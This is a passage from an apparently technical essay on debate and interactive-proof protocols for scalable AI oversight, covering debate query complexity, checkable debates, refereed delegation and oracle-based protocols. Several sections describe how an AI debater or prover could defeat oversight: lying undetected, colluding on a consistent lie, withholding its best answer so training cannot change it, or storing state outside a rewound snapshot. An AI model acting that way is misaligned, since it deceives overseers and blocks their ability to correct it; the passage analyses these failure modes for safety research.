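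Only the rules of the debate make the 3 that Alice writes for the range 9–16 a claim about primes. The judge never counts the primes in that range, but Bob can challenge the 3, and Alice must then split her claim into smaller ones until she reaches one the judge can test. A statement in a debate therefore means whatever its maker must defend when challenged, whereas the judge of a PCP interprets a table as the nearest codeword.

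This also applies to statements that nobody challenges. In one of Irving and colleagues' games, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may show the judge one pixel. If Alice says that a pixel is green, Bob can disprove a lie by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. In another example, Alice says that the first mistake in a very long proof is Lemma 23.8. By calling it the first, she has accepted everything before it, so she cannot then reject earlier statements one after another.

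Irving and colleagues measured the value of commitment in a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four pixels, which two debaters took turns choosing and could not falsify. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge recognised 48.2% of the digits. The honest debater won 59.7% of the time if any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, and 85.2% if the liar had to name a particular wrong digit at the start. The debaters were search programs that could test moves on the judge, so these figures reflect near-perfect play rather than what trained agents would learn.

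### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the central claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They assume this rather than prove it, and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question. It holds in a precise sense in the prime-counting debate, because every lie leaves a false count that Bob can point to, but other debates may not give the honest side this advantage.

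An honest player's chance of winning depends heavily on which moves the rules allow. In a six-pixel version of the digit experiment, most successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. An honest player could have proved that a digit was not an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules allowed players to show only nonzero pixels, which excluded black ones.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats the link between winning and truth as an open question. It studies "feature debates", in which debaters may only make statements about elementary features of the world. Suppose the features are 16 random bits and the question is whether the number of 1s is even. Even after the debaters have revealed 15 bits, the judge can only guess. If the debaters may also make claims about half of the bits at a time, four splits are enough to answer the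 question, as they were for the primes.

How the parts of an argument combine also matters. If a total is wrong, at least one of the counts that make it up must be wrong. But many real conclusions rest on several weak pieces of evidence, and such a conclusion can be wrong even if every piece is true. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point, so that the opponent could attack only overconfidence. They concede that people find such arguments hard to judge, and that it is unclear whether focusing on one consideration works in general.

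The opponent must be able to find the lie. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues therefore propose using two copies of the same system. This makes the debaters equally strong but does not guarantee that either can find every error.

Bob must also want to expose the lie, and the zero-sum rule is meant to ensure this. If both debaters were rewarded for honesty instead, they could earn the reward by agreeing on a consistent lie, because the trainers have no independent test of honesty. Irving and colleagues worry that even under the zero-sum rule, two honest debaters could forget during training how to point out lies, because neither hears any. One could then start lying and win for a while.

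*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true before developers could rely on debate. According to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, debate also needs guarantees that training explores enough of the possible behaviour, a way to deal with arguments whose flaws nobody can find, and good human input. Exploration matters because a debater might withhold its best answer so that training cannot reinforce it, which UK AISI lists as an open problem. Under the zero-sum rule, such a debater has a reason to give that answer only if it cares more about winning than about avoiding being changed by training.

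*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* says that debate reaches PSPACE if its answers only have to be correct under optimal play, but only NP if a polynomial-time judge must be able to verify them. One reader objected that physical machines probably cannot solve problems outside P. If so, no real debater can play these games optimally, and arguments about optimal play do not show that real debaters are safe. Another reader replied that it is still useful to know what happens under optimal play, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if they can prove that it would find the best strategy given unlimited resources.

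The reply is a reasonable defence of the theorem, which shows that a judge's lack of time need not limit what debate can settle. But it does not show that nearly perfect debaters give nearly reliable verdicts. Suppose Alice's claim about the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ contains a single false entry, and Bob picks the half that contains it 99% of the time, independently at each split. He will make all 300 choices correctly in only about 5% of debates, and the judge will accept the false total in the rest.

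## How much of a debate the judge must read

In the debate about the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, the judge makes only one primality test but must also check 300 additions, and the counts in them contain about 90,000 binary digits in total. Reading these digits could take a human judge more effort than the rest of the debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how few bits a judge needs to read to decide a debate correctly. They consider a function f that maps each n-bit input to 0 or 1. Both debaters see the input. Alice argues that the value is 1, Bob argues that it is 0, and they take turns writing bits. The judge then reads bits one at a time from the input or the debate, and can choose each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right verdict, provided that the debater who is right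 plays perfectly.

DQC(f) counts each bit the judge reads equally, whether it comes from the input or the debate. The definition does not limit how much the debaters write or how long the judge computes. DQC(f) is at most n, because the judge can always read the whole input and compute f without help.

### Cross-examination on eight gates

The main tool is cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

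Suppose Alice claims that the assignment 111 satisfies φ = (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z). The claim is false because the last clause fails. A circuit for φ needs eight logic gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. Alice must write down the output of every gate.

| Gate | What it computes | True value | Alice writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | not x | 0 | 0 |
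| 001 | not y | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | not z | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | x or y | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | gate 000 or z | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | gate 001 or gate 010 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | gate 011 and gate 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | gate 110 and gate 101 | 0 | 1 |

Bob looks for a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, and writes its address, 101. In earlier examples this string was a number or an assignment, but here it tells the judge where to look. The judge reads six bits: the three bits of the address, Alice's value for gate 101, and her values for its inputs, gates 001 and 010. Alice wrote that "0 or 0" is 1, so she loses.

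Alice could have moved the error to another gate, but she would still have lost. If she had written 1 for gate 001, gate 101 would have followed correctly from its inputs, but gate 001 would have been wrong, and the judge could have checked it by reading y. If all eight values had followed from their inputs, the last would have been 0, so Bob would have pointed to the last gate and the judge would have ruled against Alice. When Alice's claim is true, she writes the true values and Bob has no error to point to.

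For a circuit with s gates, Bob's pointer takes log s bits (logarithms here are to base 2), so

DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3.

The bound is useless for φ, since six bits are more than the three it takes to read x, y and z. It becomes useful for large circuits, because doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit. With 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads 23 bits, and with 2⁴⁰ gates the judge reads 43.

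Alice's list for 2⁴⁰ gates takes up about 137 gigabytes, and someone has to store it so that the judge can look up any entry. Without Bob, checking one gate at random would find a single wrong gate with probability about one in a trillion, because the list, unlike a PCP, doesn't spread the error across many entries.

The count of 43 bits both overstates and understates what a human judge would have to do. Forty of the bits are only an address, which a person could follow like a link, so there is only one step to understand. But the judge must also know which kind of gate belongs at that address and which other gates feed it, and the definition doesn't count this knowledge. A short plan of the circuit is enough if the circuit repeats a simple pattern, as it does when it simulates an ordinary computer, but an irregular circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates would need a very large plan.

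Another method works for shallow circuits and does not require Alice to write out the gate values. The debaters start at the output and work back to the input. At an "and" gate, Bob points to an input that he says is 0, and at an "or" gate, Alice points to an input that she says is 1. On the assignment 111, Bob points to the clause "not y or not z", Alice has to choose one of its two parts, and the judge finds that this part is false. The judge reads one bit per layer of the circuit and one bit of the input. For φ that is at most four bits, if "not" gates are applied only to x, y and z and are not counted in the layers. A circuit with a million gates in 1,000 layers would need up to 1,001 bits, so cross-examination, which needs 23 bits, is far better there.

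### Cross-examining the judge's own work

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' most useful step is to apply cross-examination to the judge's procedure. Suppose a debate has a judge who reads everything and then decides by a procedure that a circuit with m gates can carry out. At the end of the debate, Alice adds the value of every gate in that circuit, which gives the judge's decision and all the working behind it. Bob points to one gate, and a new judge checks it, reading only log m + 3 bits however long the debate was.

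In the debate about primes, Alice would write out the 300 additions and the primality test as well as her counts. If this takes 2⁴⁰ gates, the judge reads 43 bits instead of about 90,000.

Repeating the trick does not reduce the number of bits the judge must read. A judge who reads ℓ bits from a fixed list looks at only ℓ places, but if each bit can change where the judge looks next, the number of possible places can be almost 2 to the power ℓ. A circuit that covers all of them can be just as large, and the number of bits to read, which is the logarithm of the circuit's size plus three, is then about ℓ + 3.

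The lemma requires the judge's procedure to be an explicit circuit, because otherwise Alice has no steps to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a language model whose structure the debaters cannot exploit.

### Why the answer is PSPACE/poly

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a close relative of DEBATE = PSPACE for judges who read very little:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

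The suffix "/poly" means that the judge also receives an advice string that depends only on the length of the input. The string has polynomial length and is always correct, but it need not be computable.

The theorem needs advice because the definition of DQC allows a different judge for each n. Number all computer programs, and let f equal 1 on every input of length n if the n-th program eventually stops, and 0 if it does not. For each n, f has the same value on all inputs of length n, so a judge that always outputs that value is correct without reading anything. No algorithm can decide f without advice, because that would solve the halting problem, but one bit of advice for each length is enough.

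The proof that every problem in PSPACE/poly has a debate whose judge reads O(log n) bits starts from the problem's ordinary debate. The judge in that debate can be a polynomial-size circuit with the advice built in. If the circuit has nᶜ gates for some constant c, cross-examination reduces what the judge must read to c log n + 3 bits.

The proof in the other direction starts with a judge who reads at most a log n bits, for some constant a:

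1. The judge has one possible place for the first read, two for the next, depending on what the first bit was, then four, and so on. That makes fewer than nᵃ places in total.
2. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never read. Later moves may depend on a skipped round, so the honest debater imagines that the opponent wrote 0 there and carries on. This leaves a debate of polynomial length.
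3. A table of polynomial size can list where the judge looks after each possible series of bits, and which verdict the judge gives at the end.
4. With this table as advice, a polynomial-time judge can decide the debate, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

### Is 20 bits enough for a million?

The counting in step 1 also shows that DQC(f) is greater than log n if f depends on all n bits of its input. A judge who reads ℓ bits of a debate can look at no more than 2^ℓ − 1 different places across all possible debates. Each input bit must be among these places, since the judge would otherwise give the same verdict when changing that bit changes the answer. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, which makes ℓ greater than log n.

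With 19 reads, the judge has 524,287 possible places to look, and with 20 it has 1,048,575. A function that depends on all of a million bits therefore needs at least 20 reads. Parity, which is 1 when the number of 1s is odd, comes close to this minimum. Cross-examination takes 23 reads, because a chain of 999,999 gates that each add two bits modulo 2 computes parity.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem being decided". Their theorems do not support this. Twenty is the minimum, and the upper bound grows with the circuit that does the judging:

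| Size of the judging circuit, for n = 1,000,000 | Bits that are certainly enough |
|---|---|
| n | 23 |
| n² | 43 |
| n³ | 63 |
| n⁵ | 103 |

These numbers are still tiny, and for problems in PSPACE/poly the reading grows only with the logarithm of the input length, though the constant in front of the logarithm depends on the problem. Most functions of a million bits lie outside PSPACE/poly, and for them a judge who reads so little cannot decide the answer. There are so many functions of a million bits that judges who read 999,900 bits, counting every possible reading plan, can decide only a negligible share of them.

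It is hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more reads than the minimum. Suppose someone showed that a problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 reads. By the bound for cross-examination, log s + 3 would have to be at least as large, so every circuit for the problem would have at least 8n gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n. Proving the log n + 6 bound would therefore be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, even though for a million-bit input it would only raise the required number of reads from 20 to 26.

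Brown-Cohen and colleagues see two possible explanations. One is that all efficiently computable functions have very low debate query complexity, in which case "around 20" may be nearly right for them. The other is that some have much higher complexity, in which case counting the judge's reads could offer a new way to prove that circuits must be large.

### Coins save almost nothing when the input counts

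Tossing coins barely reduces how much of a debate the judge must read, although it lets a judge check a PCP by reading a constant number of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if f depends on all n of its input bits, a coin-tossing judge who errs with probability at most 1/3 still needs at least log n − 3 reads, or 17 for a million bits.

The inputs 101 and 111 for φ show why. They differ only in y, and φ is true for 101 and false for 111. Suppose Alice argues as she honestly would on 101 and Bob argues as he honestly would on 111, each replying to what the other has written. The transcript could then come from a debate about either input, with Alice honest if the input is 101 and Bob honest if it is 111. The judge cannot tell from the transcript which verdict is right, and so has to read y.

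The same construction works for each of the n input bits. For any fixed sequence of coin flips, a judge who makes fewer than log n − 3 reads can reach fewer than n/8 places. For at least seven in eight of the input bits, the judge therefore gives the same verdict on both inputs of the pair, and so is wrong on one of them.

Tossing coins can't save the judge much reading on harder problems either. If a coin-tossing judge reads q bits of a debate, cross-examination lets a judge without coins decide the same problem by reading at most about q + log N + 10 bits, where N is the combined length of the input and the debate.

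### Debates that a judge can sample

An older theorem seems to contradict this. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who is too busy to hear more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They prove that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can pick a few bits at random and still find out who won. In their notation,

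PSPACE = PCD(log n, 1).

A polynomial-time judge who tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. The judge always accepts a true claim if Alice plays correctly, and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/2 if Bob plays correctly.

The proof first lets the judge read a constant number of whole rounds. In a formula like ∃x∀y∃z φ but with 300 variables, Alice and Bob set the variables in turn. If each wrote only one value per round, a judge who read a few rounds would learn almost nothing. Each debater therefore repeats their earlier answers in every move and adds a reply to the opponent's latest challenge. Because a debater can misreport what either side wrote before, the moves may contain several branches, each with a different history of play.

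The judge first reads the last move from each side. If the two moves agree on one complete assignment, the judge checks whether it satisfies the formula. If they don't agree, at least one debater has been stalling, and the judge compares a randomly chosen earlier pair of moves with the final pair. A debater who has withdrawn an answer or ignored a valid challenge loses.

Suppose the claim is false and Bob is honest. An earlier move by Alice can pass this comparison only if it takes the final shared line of play further than any of her valid moves before it. With n variables, this can happen at most n − 1 times. In a debate of g rounds, Alice therefore succeeds in stalling with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3), which is about 1% for 300 variables and 60,000 rounds.

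The debaters write their moves in an error-correcting code so that the judge can read single bits instead of whole rounds. In an extra round at the end, Alice adds a PCP for each possible outcome of the judge's coins. Each PCP proves that the original judge would have accepted the decoded moves, or that Bob encoded one of his moves badly. Since Bob might write anything, Alice also copies his moves into her own code and proves, bit by bit, that the copies are accurate. The judge samples these proofs.

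Like the PCP theorem, this result has an equivalent form about the share of clauses that can be satisfied. In ∃x∀y∃z φ, Alice can always satisfy two of the three clauses, but Bob can stop her from satisfying all three. Condon and colleagues show that even approximating to within some constant factor how many clauses she can guarantee is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

Repeating the histories makes these debates long. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, avoids the repetition with a code for two-way conversations, which lets the parties recover the intended messages even if an adversary changes a constant fraction of the symbols. The debaters must use this code, and a short auxiliary debate settles whether they did. If Alice's claim is false, Bob can then keep the transcript far from every transcript that the judge would accept, so one PCP of proximity at the end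 is enough. For an ordinary debate with a judging circuit of s gates, the resulting debate has length s times a power of log s.

In *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues replace Bob with a player who chooses every move at random. The judge can still decide every problem in PSPACE using O(log n) coin flips and reading a constant number of bits of the debate. This is a version of IP = PSPACE in which the judge reads only a few of the random challenges and the replies to them.

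### Why the theorems agree

Condon and colleagues count only the bits of the debate that the judge reads. Their judge also reads the whole input, so it knows y even when a transcript fits both 101 and 111. For a function that depends on a million input bits, their judge reads all of them, plus a constant number of bits of the debate.

The lower bound does not hold for Condon and colleagues' judge because its reads of the input are not counted. The papers also set different requirements for a coin-tossing judge, but this difference is not enough to explain the gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues begin with a debate that has a judge without coins, and their coin-tossing judge must reproduce that judge's verdict with probability at least 2/3 whenever at least one debater is honest. Condon and colleagues build the debate around the coins from the start, so their judge has no other judge to match.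 But because it tosses only O(log n) coins, a slower judge without coins could go through every outcome and accept only if all of them lead to acceptance. After a few repetitions to reduce the error, Condon and colleagues' judge would match this slower judge whenever the debater who is right plays correctly.

Condon and colleagues point out that a judge who reads a constant number of debate bits without tossing coins can decide only the problems in P, which a polynomial-time judge can decide without a debate. The judge needs to know where to look, and an address among polynomially many places takes about log n bits. In cross-examination, Bob supplies the address, so it counts toward the bits the judge reads, whereas in a checkable debate it comes from the coin tosses, which do not count as reading.

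| | PCP theorem | Checkable debate | Debate query complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | One prover | Two debaters | Two debaters |
| Problems covered | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE/poly |
| Coin tosses | O(log n) | O(log n) | None |
| Reading the input | Free | Free | Counted |
| Bits that count | Constant | Constant | O(log n) |
| How the judge picks places | From the input and coins | From the input and coins | From the bits read so far |
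| Judge's time | Polynomial | Polynomial | No limit in the definition |

### A judge with almost no memory

A judge may have time to read everything but be unable to remember it. Suppose the judge has a fixed amount of memory and can only read the debate from beginning to end. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* notes that without coin flips, this judge can decide only the regular languages, the problems that a machine with fixed memory can already solve alone, such as whether a string contains an even number of 1s. With a constant number of coin flips, the judge can decide the problems in P, or those in EXP if Bob may also hide some of his messages from Alice.

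The construction for P uses machines with several reading heads that move back and forth over the input. Every problem in P has a machine of this kind in which Alice and Bob take turns choosing some of the steps. In the debate they act out a run of the machine, and after each step Alice reports the symbol under every head. The judge has only one head, so he secretly picks one of the machine's heads at random and follows it. He catches Alice if she misreports the symbol under that head, and because she doesn't know which head he is following, any lie she tells may be caught.

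But a lie that the judge misses can send the simulated machine into an endless loop. The judge then never reaches the next round, where it would choose a head again. Repetition therefore reduces the chance that the judge accepts a false claim, but not the chance that it runs forever.

Gezer solves this problem by letting Bob concede a round when Alice lies and the judge misses it. The judge then starts a new round with a new secret head. Alice wins if she gets through all the rounds, which she always does when the claim is true because she never has to lie. On a false claim, she has to lie again in every round, with the same risk of being caught each time. For a machine with four heads, Gezer's bounds give 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses for an error of 1%, whatever the length of the input.

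The guarantee still depends on what the debater who is right does. If Bob sees a lie and does not concede, the judge may run forever. Gezer leaves open whether another design could guarantee that every debate ends.

### Refereed delegation

Computer scientists have also built working systems based on settling one disputed step. In refereed delegation, a client with a weak computer gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one is honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol for any efficiently computable function.

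Suppose two servers report different results for a run of 2⁴⁰ steps. The client asks both for a hash of the machine's complete state halfway through. If the hashes match, the disagreement started in the second half; otherwise it started in the first. After 40 such comparisons, the client has found a single step where the servers agree on the state before it but not after it. The client asks for the small part of the state that this step uses, checks it against the agreed hash, and carries out the step.

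Cross-examination would require one party to write out all 2⁴⁰ steps where the judge could look them up. In this protocol the servers send only short hashes, but the exchange takes more rounds, and soundness depends on the assumption that no server can feasibly find two states with the same hash. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype, Quin, that applies the protocol to ordinary Windows programs. They tested it on commercial cloud servers and judged it practical for both the servers and the client.

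The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a one-round protocol that needs no assumption about hashes. It works only for computations that a suitably regular, shallow circuit can carry out. Even for these computations, every one-round protocol with a single server known at the time relied on a computational assumption.

According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), a company now uses one of these delegation protocols commercially. The provers are self-interested competitors, and the protocol gives them a reason to be truthful.

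*Verde* (2025) adapts refereed delegation to the training of machine-learning models. The method requires each step to have exactly one correct result. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because different chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounding. Two honest trainers could then disagree, and the client could not tell a rounding difference from a lie. *Verde* therefore includes a software library that fixes the order of operations. It also needs at least one honest trainer, so its designers want trainers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, as they might if they all rented machines in the same data centre.

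## When the judgement is a black box

Suppose an AI system has drafted a contract with 1,000 passages, and a lawyer can say whether any given passage is acceptable. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give a long contract as an example of work that people could not practically check in full every time a system in training needs feedback. The claim "all 1,000 passages are acceptable" is logically simple, but checking it depends on the lawyer's judgement, which nobody can write out as a rule that turns a passage's wording into a yes or a no.

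Theorists therefore model the lawyer as an oracle. Guan and colleagues define an oracle as a fixed function whose answer to a question does not depend on earlier questions. People are less consistent, because they get tired and may change their minds when someone rewords the question. The model also doesn't address whether the lawyer is right. At best, a proof about a computation with this oracle shows what would follow from the lawyer's answers if someone collected them all.

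### One bad passage among a thousand

Suppose exactly one passage is bad and a prover claims that all of them are acceptable. A judge who asks the lawyer about 20 random passages finds the bad one with probability 2%, and needs to ask about 500 for an even chance. No method of proof can improve on this if every prover wants the judge to accept. The argument works for any number N of passages:

1. Take any method that always accepts when all N passages are acceptable, and in which the judge puts at most q questions to the lawyer.
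2. Consider how it runs when all N passages really are acceptable. There must be some passage that the judge asks about with probability at most q/N.
3. Make that passage bad, and let the provers behave exactly as they did before.
4. The judge can notice the change only by asking about that passage, so the judge accepts the false claim with probability at least 1 − q/N.

To keep the error at 1/2 or less, the judge must ask at least N/2 questions, as many as plain sampling takes. Putting the provers in separate rooms doesn't lower this bound. Cryptography doesn't help either, because dishonest provers only have to act like honest ones, which takes no extra computing power.

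Debate avoids the problem at step 3. Bob wants the judge to reject, so he behaves differently when the contract is bad. He writes down the number of the bad passage, which takes ten bits, and the judge asks the lawyer about that passage alone. If all the passages are acceptable, the lawyer says yes to whichever one Bob names, and Alice wins.

### Why the lawyer cannot become a polynomial

The sum-check protocol catches a single error in a huge computation by turning the computation into a polynomial. A contract with four passages is enough to show why this fails with a lawyer. Number the passages 00, 01, 10 and 11, and write L₀₀, L₀₁, L₁₀ and L₁₁ for the lawyer's answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The simplest polynomial that agrees with the lawyer is

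(1 − a)(1 − b)L₀₀ + (1 − a)bL₀₁ + a(1 − b)L₁₀ + abL₁₁.

Setting a = 1 and b = 0, for example, leaves only L₁₀. At the point (5, 10), the four answers have weights 36, −40, −45 and 50. The value there is 1 if all four answers are yes, but −49 if the last answer is no, which is 52 in the field of 101 elements. The bad passage changes the value at all but 201 of the 10,201 points, so a judge who could look up a random point would catch it with probability 98%.

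The judge could work out such a value for the formula φ from its clauses. Here the value at (5, 10) depends on all four answers, and the contract has no passage (5, 10) for the lawyer to read. For a contract with 1,000 passages, the value at a random point would depend on nearly all of the lawyer's answers, so the judge would have to collect them first.

### Which theorems survive an oracle

A theorem relativises if it holds whatever oracle the parties share. The oracle is written as a superscript, so PSPACEᴼ is the class of problems that a machine with polynomial memory can solve if it can ask an oracle O questions. Proofs that only follow a computation step by step usually relativise. For example, the proof that NP lies inside PSPACE still works if checking the certificate includes asking a lawyer questions. Proofs that rewrite the computation as polynomials usually do not relativise.

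DEBATE = PSPACE relativises because its proof doesn't depend on how the judge's final check works. If the formula in the formula game contains questions to the lawyer, the judge asks them at the end. In the debate that halves a long computation, the last disputed step may be a question to the lawyer, and the judge asks that one question. Conversely, a machine that goes through all lines of play can ask whatever the judge would have asked. Chen and colleagues conclude that adding a second, opposing prover is one way to recover relativisation.

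Cross-examination also works if the circuit includes gates that consult the lawyer. Bob points to such a gate, and the judge asks the lawyer the question written there. However, the judge has to read the whole question, which may be long. Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, recall a dispute about this point, the "Great Oracle Debate of 1993". Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani had shown that even the simplest way of checking a computation piece by piece can fail with an oracle, because a judge with very little memory cannot ask the oracle a long question. Fortnow replied that the method still works if the judge has suitable access to the oracle.

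Four results show where proofs without an opponent fail, and they cover different situations.

Fortnow and Sipser (1988) constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proof. "All 2ⁿ answers are yes" is a coNP claim because a single no refutes it, but a polynomial-time judge can ask only a tiny share of the 2ⁿ questions. Aaronson and colleagues add that, relative to the same oracle, some coNP problems have no proof even with several separated provers.

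*The Random Oracle Hypothesis Is False* (Richard Chang and colleagues, 1994) shows that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every oracle whose answers are random, although it is true without an oracle. This refutes the hypothesis that whatever holds for almost all random oracles also holds without one. Failure with an oracle is therefore a poor guide to ordinary computation, but it matters directly when the computation includes a person.

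In both of these results the judge could not ask all the questions. With 1,000 passages the judge could, but would like to ask far fewer. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan (2025) proved that no interactive proof lets the judge do this for every computation with an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that if a computation puts many questions to a random oracle and its output depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Siqi Liu, 2020) is another paper that Guan and colleagues cite for the conclusion that efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations of this kind. They add that the conclusion holds even if the judge needs protection only from provers with feasible computing power.

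These theorems rule out a single method that works for all computations and all oracles. They leave room for methods that work for some.

### A requirement for AI safety

In June 2025 UK AISI's alignment team argued that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it holds for every oracle. The judge in such a proof may be a person, and nobody can write a person's judgement down as a circuit or evaluate it at a point in a finite field. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities AI systems will have in future. A theorem that relativises doesn't depend on what those capabilities are.

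This requirement favours debate over the sum-check protocol and PCPs. It is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is stricter than the argument for it justifies. A theorem that relativises has to hold for every oracle, including those that answer at random, and human judgement is not random. A method could fail for some strange oracle and still work for every question anyone would put to a lawyer. The requirement also does not apply when the judge is an explicit program, such as the kernel that checks Lean proofs.

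### Spot checks on a robust computation

Chen and colleagues accept the requirement but object to the assumptions debate makes to meet it. Debate assumes that the two AI models have equal abilities and proper incentives to debate, and that one of them is truthful. The last assumption worries them most because it depends on Irving and colleagues' unproven claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They look instead for a proof with one prover, who may be dishonest.

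No such proof can work for every computation, so they require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A 700 to 300 vote of 1,000 lawyers is robust to changes in 19.9% of the answers, because changing 199 of them cannot overturn the majority. The claim that 1,000 passages are all acceptable is not robust at all, because one changed answer can reverse it.

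In some computations, later questions depend on earlier answers, so changing one answer can change the questions that follow. Chen and colleagues count only the answers that someone changed, and give true answers to the new questions. The final output must still be the same.

Their simplest protocol uses a hash, as Kilian's does:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the judge a hash of the list.
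2. The prover shows, by Kilian's method, that it knows a list with this hash, and that the computation would ask exactly these questions and output "yes" if the listed answers were right.
3. The judge picks 2/ε random places in the list. The prover reveals the question and answer at each place, and the judge puts the same questions to the oracle.

The answers are now bits on a list, so step 2 is an explicit computation that a PCP can check without the oracle. This step does not check whether the answers are true. If the correct output is "no", robustness means that any list leading to "yes" must contain more than a fraction ε of wrong answers. The judge's random questions miss all of them with probability below 1/e², or about 14%. If ε is 1%, the judge needs 200 questions, whether the full computation uses ten thousand answers or ten billion.

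Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is robust, meaning that a wrong output already requires many wrong answers. This assumption replaces the error-correcting code in a PCP, which re-encodes the computation so that a single error spreads to many places.

A hash is secure only against provers with feasible computing power, so the paper also gives protocols that need no such assumption. In the simpler one, the judge and the prover run an interactive proof of proximity, which lets a judge who reads only a few places in a string reject it if it is far from every acceptable string. The judge has to get the contents of those places from the prover, who might invent them. So the judge checks each answer with the oracle, and the prover gives a second, ordinary interactive proof that the questions are the ones the computation would send to the oracle.

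This is enough if no question depends on an earlier answer. If some do, the prover could rely on one version of the early answers in one part of the proof and a slightly different version in another. To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum of each level of answers at the start. Two different lists that are both close to the same reference list cannot have the same checksum, so the prover has to use one version throughout.

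The number of questions to the oracle varies by protocol. In the table, D is the depth of the circuit, d is the number of levels of follow-up questions, and the error in the first two rows is 2^−σ. The entries omit constant and logarithmic factors.

| Setting | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no follow-up questions | Any prover | σ/ε | D |
| Robust, with follow-up questions | Any prover | σd/ε | d × D |
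| Robust, with a hash | Feasible provers | 1/ε | Constant |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Feasible provers | 1 | Logarithmic |

The protocols that are sound against any prover reduce the oracle's time but not always the judge's, because their messages grow with ε times the number of questions in the full computation. For a million questions and ε = 1%, this product is 10,000. A computation that is robust to 1% is also robust to 0.1%, so the judge can use the smaller ε. This lowers the product to 1,000 but makes the judge ask ten times as many questions.

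### Oracles that are polynomials

The protocol in the last row needs only one question and does not require robustness. It assumes that the oracle O is a low-degree polynomial and that the judge can question it at any point of the field. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is the prover's answer. If the answers are honest, F(u) equals O(G(u)) at every point u, including points that correspond to no real question. The judge picks a random u, the prover reveals G(u) and F(u), and the judge asks the oracle the single question G(u) and compares its answer with F(u). One false answer makes F and O(G) different polynomials, which agree at only a small share of the points.

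A lawyer cannot be such an oracle, for the same reason they could not rule on passage (5, 10). Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, such as a copy of the web, because any database has a polynomial that agrees with it. But the polynomial's value at a random point can depend on every entry, so someone the judge trusts would have to compute it. Aaronson and Wigderson had shown in 2009 that IP = PSPACE and MIP = NEXP also hold with an oracle if the proof may use a polynomial version of it. Chen and colleagues see their protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might one day include some kinds of human judgement.

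### Rewinding the prover

A computer can save and restore an AI model's state, and Guan and colleagues use this to commit a prover to its answers without a hash. The judge saves the prover's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking the next one, so the prover answers each question with no memory of the earlier ones.

Rewinding the prover between questions stops a live prover from passing every check on the four-node graph with no three-colouring by changing the colour of B from one question to the next. Suppose the judge asks for the colour of B, rewinds the prover, and then asks for the colour of C. The prover's answer about B cannot depend on which other node the judge will choose, so its answers for the four nodes form a fixed colouring. The judge therefore catches the prover with probability at least 1/6 per check, just as with a written colouring.

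Two provers in separate rooms also have to act like a written proof, but if the judge checks only one bit against the second prover, the chance of catching a lie can be divided by the number of bits the judge reads. With rewinding, the chance stays as high as with a written proof.

The guarantee fails if the prover can store anything outside the state that the judge restores. For example, the prover could look up its earlier answers in a file on another machine. The saved state must also include the prover's source of random numbers. Rewinding requires the judge to control the machine, so it does not work on a human prover or on a company that runs its own model and sends back only answers.

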